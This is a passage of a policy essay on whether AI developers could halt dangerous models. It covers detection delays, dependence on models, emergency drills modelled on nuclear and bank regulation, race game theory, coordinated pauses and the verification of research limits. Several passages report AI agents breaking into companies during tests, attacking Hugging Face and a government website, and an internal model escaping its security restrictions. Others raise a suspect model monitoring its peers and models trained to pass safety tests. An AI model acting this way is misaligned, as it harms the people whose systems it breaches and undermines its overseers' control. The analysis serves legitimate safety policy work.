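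Other developers were also slow to learn of or disclose what their models had done. On 30 July, Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models, which it had discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Some of those runs dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google may have known earlier, so the four-month gap shows a delay in disclosure, but not necessarily in detection.

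Outsiders can also struggle to tell whose model is responsible. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If neither the victim nor an expert observer can identify the developer, the developer has to notice the agents itself and may be the only one who can stop them.

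By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic presents this mainly as protection against theft, sabotage and tampering, but it could also help the company prepare to halt, because it has to notice a problem before it can stop it.

### When the company needs the model too

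Halting a model's internal use becomes more disruptive as a developer's staff come to depend on the model. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The company says in its roadmap that it increasingly relies on its models to write high-stakes code.

How much a halt would slow the company depends on what staff can use instead. Suppose a model doubles a research team's output. If the team loses the model and has no substitute, its output falls by half. If it can use an older model that multiplies its unaided output by 1.6, its output falls by only a fifth. The share of output lost is 1 − *f*/*m*, where *m* and *f* are the multiples of unaided output that the team achieves with the current model and the fallback.

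Now suppose that the company's next model multiplies output by 4. The team would lose three quarters of its output without any model, and 60 percent with the old fallback. To keep the loss at a fifth, the company would need a fallback that multiplies output by 3.2. A fallback that was adequate last year may therefore no longer be enough, and the real losses could be larger than the formula implies if staff have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

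An older model is also useful only if it doesn't have the same problem. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency. Switching from one of those models to another would not have helped much.

The dependence extends to safety work. Mathur reports that Anthropic is using Claude to help write secure replacements for outside software. The company also wants AI to search its development records for threats and to investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. If Anthropic suspected that a model was working against it, that model might be the one monitoring the others. Managers would then have to choose between trusting a suspect model and losing much of their monitoring when they most needed it.

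A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a separately trained model for monitoring, or enough people who can read the logs themselves. Both cost money in ordinary times and do little to speed up the next launch. An outsider should therefore treat them as better evidence that the developer is prepared to stop than another layer of filters, which the company needs to sell its product.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research gives staff a little practice at working without it. But the wait only postpones a benefit, and it gives them no practice at giving up a model they have used every day for six months, which would be much harder.

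### How regulators grade nuclear plants and banks

In two other industries, outsiders assess whether companies are ready for an emergency. American nuclear plants have to rehearse their emergency response in front of inspectors, and large American banks submit plans that regulators can reject.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each operating plant to hold a full emergency exercise at least every two years. Staff know the date but not the scenario, and plants must vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle. Commission inspectors watch the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses state and local authorities.

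Under the standards, operators must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the signs becoming available, and must then notify state and local governments within another 15. The commission publishes how often each plant's operators make these decisions and notifications correctly and on time. If the figure over two years falls below 90 percent, they can expect more inspections.

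Inspectors also compare their own observations with the plant's critique of itself. If the plant missed a serious weakness in its performance, that counts against it. This gives the company a reason to find mistakes that a simple pass mark would encourage it to hide.

Plant owners take the exercises seriously because they can lose permission to operate. If the commission finds serious gaps in emergency preparedness and the owner does not correct them within four months, the commission must consider shutting the reactor down. The completed Shoreham plant on Long Island never entered commercial service, largely because county officials were not persuaded that people could get away and refused to take part in planning an evacuation.

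After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for going bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Regulators test these plans on paper. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, as not credible, and published the letters explaining why.

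The banks had until October to correct the deficiencies. Four did, but Wells Fargo did not, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank businesses. It submitted a better plan, and they lifted the restrictions the following April. The regulators were able to judge a plan inadequate without waiting for the bank to fail, and the penalty was serious enough to make the bank rewrite it.

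But a credible plan doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Swiss authorities had a plan ready for winding down Credit Suisse when the bank ran into trouble in March 2023. They arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead, partly because they feared what winding it down would do to markets. They may well have been right, but AI developers could likewise spend years preparing a drastic measure and still choose a milder one.

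The nuclear comparison is also limited because the exercises test how well people respond to an accident, not whether they would give up a large commercial lead to prevent one. Shutting down a reactor takes seconds, often happens automatically, and does not let a competitor take the technological lead.

### What a convincing drill would need

These comparisons suggest that a developer could make a stopping drill credible by having an outsider watch it, not telling staff when it will happen, timing it, and publishing what went wrong. At Anthropic, METR's embedded evaluators could be the observers.

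The drill should begin with something for staff to notice, because that is where the response to the Hugging Face attack was slow. An evaluator could plant records of a fictional agent leaving its permitted environment, then wait. A drill that began with a manager announcing an emergency would skip the hardest part. The evaluator could record four times:

- how long staff take to notice the planted evidence
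- how long they then take to reach someone who can order a halt
- how long that person takes to decide
- how long it takes to stop every running copy of the model, including copies on partners' computers

The third time is the closest any drill could come to measuring willingness. OpenAI's idea of testing against business pressure would help. The evaluator could schedule the drill for the week of a launch, or have a senior colleague argue that the warning is probably false. The person deciding must not know that the emergency is fictional until they have given or refused the order.

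Cutting off customers without warning would be reckless if some of them were hospitals. A developer could instead withdraw the model only from its own staff for a day, which would also measure how much the company depends on the model. Anthropic has done something similar for security, by building prototypes of extremely secure working environments and doing its usual work in them to see how much productivity it would lose.

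An observer would need to check that the model was no longer running. To protect the integrity of its systems, Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. An evaluator might also be able to use a mature version to confirm that staff had switched to the fallback and were not secretly using the withdrawn model.

A developer that published a drill failure could help attackers if it described a weakness it had not yet repaired. It could instead publish the four drill times immediately and the technical explanation after the repair. The times alone would be informative, particularly if they improved from one drill to the next. A developer that reported only perfect drills would deserve some suspicion, because nuclear plants still find things to correct after decades of practice.

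A company that had prepared could run a drill of this kind with little trouble, while an unprepared company would be embarrassed by it. But a company that faithfully rehearsed a one-day halt could still refuse to halt for six months.

Amodei's proposals for federal law, as Mathur summarises them, don't specifically require a company to show that it can stop a model. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. That proposal could also give evaluators the right to call a drill without warning.

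## Whether one developer's restraint changes what its rivals do

Suppose a developer runs such a drill well enough to convince its rivals that it would halt a dangerous model. They could slow down too, or use a halt to overtake it. If they overtake it with a less carefully developed model, its restraint will have done little to protect anyone.

### Why competitors take less care

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its speed is its ability minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in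 between if a rival wins safely. The more hostile the teams are, the less they value a rival's safe win.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If the leader takes more care than 0.1, the other team can overtake it by taking less. The leader therefore limits its care to 0.1 and wins, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. If the teams instead value a rival's safe win at half their own, the leader can double its care to 0.2, because the follower would rather lose to the leader than win by taking less care.

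Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. If the teams are fully hostile and each has a random ability between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' abilities also adds to the danger. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, two hostile teams each choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent. With five teams, it falls from 83 to 80 percent. Teams that know they are almost level cut their care to nearly nothing, and the extra care taken by teams with a big lead doesn't make up for it.

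METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is information of this kind, because rivals could see from it how fast they would have to go. A believable promise to halt gives them information about the developer's care instead, which can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of two hostile teams 0.1 apart, if the leader binds itself to full care, the follower can win with care of almost 0.9, so the chance of disaster drops from 90 percent to about 10 percent.

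A leader that makes the promise loses the race, so it would never promise if it didn't value a rival's safe win. But if both teams value a rival's safe win half as much as their own, the leader's payoff is about 0.45 if it promises and loses, compared with 0.2 if it races and wins. One team's restraint can therefore make its rival more careful, even when the rival still wants to win, because a restrained team is easier to beat.

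Real developers can't adjust their care this precisely, and they compete over many models, not one. The example also depends on the follower believing the promise. A follower that doesn't believe it will cut its care as before.

### When a believed promise matters most

In other situations, a developer would prefer to halt if its rivals did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer in a two-developer game.

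| | The rival halts | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer halts | 10 | 0 |
| The developer carries on | 7 | 4 |

The developer does best if both halt and worst if it halts alone. With these numbers, it should halt if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to do so. In the earlier example about preparation, an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer was willing to halt rose to 44 percent if half of unwilling developers also prepared, and to 79 percent if only a tenth did. Seeing its rival prepare would therefore persuade this developer to halt only in the second case, where preparation is a more informative signal.

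Several rivals are harder to trust than one. If any one of four rivals could spoil the halt, and each has an independent 79 percent chance of halting, the chance that all four halt is only 39 percent. The developer would need to be about 87 percent sure of each rival.

If the 7 becomes 12, a developer's best outcome is to carry on while its rival halts, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so even a fully believable promise to halt from one gives the other no reason to halt.

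People close to the industry disagree about whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, as saying that the leading American companies feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects that description. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that doing capability research at a frontier lab is irrational for anyone, and that when one lab stops, others can stop more easily. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

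The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous developers expect the next model to be. The figure of 12 is based on the assumption that getting ahead is a prize, but a developer that expects to lose control of its next model would value getting there first much less. An alarming incident can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the others do. A promise of restraint that rivals would have ignored before the incident might then influence them.

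### A plan for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out how developers could halt together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses training and release of that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
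3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step goes well beyond existing frontier safety frameworks, under which a company halts because of its own model, not a competitor's. It also depends on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett leave that open, along with how dangerous a model must be to fail.

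They describe four ways to run the scheme.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

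Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, since profit and prestige may outweigh public pressure. They think the law should eventually require pauses but consider a mutual auditor the most promising compromise. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not yet the mutual auditor they had in mind, because neither company appears to have agreed to pause if METR finds something dangerous at the other.

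Competition law may be the hardest obstacle. Competitors that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, and both the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict such agreements. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. They suggest that developers commit to pausing without discussing it with each other, or let an auditor pass on news of a failed test.

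Developers that take those precautions can't discuss their plans with each other. They have to infer each other's plans from what their rivals do, so they depend even more on costly signals. Hammond proposes a government-backed agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions from competition law that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays.

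A legal agreement could still fail in several ways. A developer might break the contract and pay the penalty if a new model was worth more than the penalty. It might also train its model to pass the tests. A company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might trigger one to hold the others back. Alaga and Schuett also worry that if developers keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities could jump when they return to large ones.

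### Pledges that depend on other signatures

A conditional pledge takes effect only when enough others have made the same one. Suppose five developers are considering a pledge to halt for six months once four of them have signed. The first to sign risks almost nothing, because it doesn't have to halt until three others have signed. In an assurance game, this removes the fear of halting alone. The pledge can even work in a prisoner's dilemma if someone enforces it, because a developer whose signature would complete the group chooses between a joint halt and a continued race.

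If the pledge takes effect only once all five companies sign, one reluctant company can block it, but if three signatures are enough, the other two companies can carry on and overtake the signatories. Until the pledge is close to taking effect, signing it is weak evidence that a company is willing to halt, because an insincere company could sign early, expecting never to have to.

One of the two remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's policy resembles a conditional pledge. It applies when every close rival can already show that its own models are safe. If every developer made that promise, each could wait for the others to go first. A conditional pledge avoids this problem because it binds all the signatories at the same time.

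Researchers, rather than companies, could make such pledges, agreeing to leave capability work for some months once enough colleagues at every leading lab had agreed too. Some might lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on American work visas could then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers' leverage may also shrink as AI does more of the research.

### From the July letter to the September essay

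There was no conditional pledge in 2026, but employees of frontier AI companies did sign a weaker letter, called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 of them signed it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run Safe Superintelligence.

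The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for a halt now. Dean Ball, who signed it, said most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the present one. The letter didn't commit anyone to stop work, but it showed each company's managers that many of their rivals' staff shared the same worry, which is useful information in an assurance game.

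In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoted their companies' promises to halt, and told them to keep those promises now. The Anthropic promise he quoted dated from 2023, and the company had dropped it in February. Nobody stopped development altogether, though OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of it.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would host embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some kinds of coordination in the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

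He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. That is about nine to seventeen times as long as Anthropic's later delay of six weeks. No company is likely to wait that long while its rivals continue, so he needs the second step.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to take that second step, in which developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limit would be based partly on perplexity. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), one possible condition for passing it is a replacement for the tools that now search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

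OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, predicting the next piece of text was on average as hard for GPT-3.5 as guessing among 2.7 equally likely options, and is as hard for the newest models as guessing among about 2.2. Pachocki expects unknown new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about two options, but did not propose that range as the limit.

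Perplexity has two serious problems as a measure. Developers test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief pointed out. A developer can also make a model much more capable after pretraining without changing its score, so a limit based on perplexity alone would restrict pretraining but leave companies free to race in later stages. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

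OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI development but set no first limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has settled who would verify the milestones, and that Reuters' report of the proposal mentioned no response from other labs.

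### What rivals matched

| Step | Support in words | Conduct by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Altman promised to match Anthropic | OpenAI signed four narrower agreements |
| Common limits (Amodei, September; Pachocki, November) | Altman endorsed Pachocki's version; Amodei wants a law that blocks models past thresholds without better safety | No agreed limit |
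| Coordination with China (Amodei, September) | The White House encouraged further cooperation | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |
| A training delay without an incident (Anthropic, November) | Altman and Brockman called for limits the same day | No new halt at OpenAI |

Companies matched each other's words much more closely than they matched each other's conduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki's first essay on slowing down appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, five days before Pachocki's second essay, Willison was comparing OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 with Anthropic's new Fable 5.2. Both companies said they planned to moderate their pace, not to stop, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

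Other developers offered less. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right" after the September essay, according to the news agency ANI, but the post committed him to nothing. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied the industry had no need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. By November, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang sounded more worried. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

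9to5Google and Business Today reported that Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access at first. Companies often launch products to a few customers first, so the restriction is weak evidence of restraint. Google DeepMind researchers responded to the idea behind Pachocki's measure by cautioning that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

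Google, Meta and xAI had also signed the White House Accord in September, but it contains no promise to slow down.

### Copying a rival or reacting to the same events

Two companies can slow down at the same time without either influencing the other. Imitation is more likely if one company acts after the other, adopts the same specific practice, and has had no trouble of its own that would explain the change.

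OpenAI's embedded evaluators are the best example of this. Altman promised them in direct response to Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had no such arrangement before. OpenAI's version fell short of Anthropic's, but it let in four outside organisations that OpenAI might otherwise have kept out. Amodei's "race to the top" appears to have worked here, at least partly.

The training pauses are much weaker evidence, because both companies' summer pauses followed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI's September pause came soon after Amodei's essay, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it came after an internal model escaped its security restrictions. OpenAI would probably have paused even without the essay.

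Pachocki also reached his views at least partly on his own. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for extreme caution on 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* quotes him as writing that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader measures were necessary. He and Amodei had both seen the Hugging Face attack and expected AI to speed up its own development.

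His November proposal seems to have been a reaction more to Anthropic's progress than to its restraint. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, traces it partly to news that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. METR's report on Anthropic had already alarmed many researchers. In the race model, a team becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is ahead. OpenAI instead asked for a common limit, as a developer in an assurance game might. But a company that has fallen behind also gains if everyone agrees to stop at the same point, so the proposal doesn't show which game OpenAI thinks it is in.

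Every developer also had political reasons to talk about limits. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and a week before Pachocki's proposal, California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards.

A clearer test would be whether a rival that has had no incident of its own postpones a training run after Anthropic's November delay. A rival would need time to decide, so OpenAI's failure to announce a delay on the same day proves little. Rivals also have trouble telling how much Anthropic has slowed down. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research.

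In his response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's strategy on different grounds, arguing that a company that races to the front to set an example also induces others to race. He considers this not worth it if the example is inadequate, particularly since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. Events in 2026 are consistent with this argument, since OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's evaluators but was also trying to match Anthropic's models.

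### Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it.

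Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated this danger. They expected American pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, and American export controls to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models, because the companies feared the Communist Party's reaction. That last argument looks much weaker now, given how close Amodei thinks Chinese models are to American ones. The first still holds for a pause of weeks, but not for the year or two that he says would help most.

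The lead might also shrink by less than the time American companies spend holding back. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, they would have less to copy if American companies withheld their newest models. A pause in training alone would do less to limit copying at first, because the companies would still be selling the models they had finished.

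An American developer that paused alone for six months would probably lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one, because American developers are close in capability. The objection about China has more force against a pause by the whole American industry, which would also need an agreement with China.

### Checking research limits between states

An agreement between governments would have to cover research as well as large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that if countries limit only computing power, AI will still improve through better algorithms and data. He lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce limits on research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt.

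Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (powerful AI chips) to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Governments would have a better chance later in the process. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need much more computing power to find out which are worth using, and large data centres are easier to detect. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could concentrate on known companies and researchers.

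Scher suggests monitoring declared companies with resident auditors, AI systems that search code for banned research, and signed statements from several employees in different divisions that no such research is under way. Governments could look for secret projects using intelligence agencies, interviews, searches and rewards for whistleblowers. Several of these measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand inspections at short notice, though none has yet done so.

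Some of the 28 measures aren't ready to use, and Scher expects that closer study may show that others are undesirable. AI systems that review code would have to resist manipulation and report violations without revealing trade secrets. Polygraphs are unreliable, though he thinks even a weak result might justify further investigation. He guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the estimate speculative.

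The task will also change as AI takes over more of the research. Software is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, especially if it runs on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor AI systems that do research far more closely than they could monitor human scientists, without raising the same legal and moral objections.
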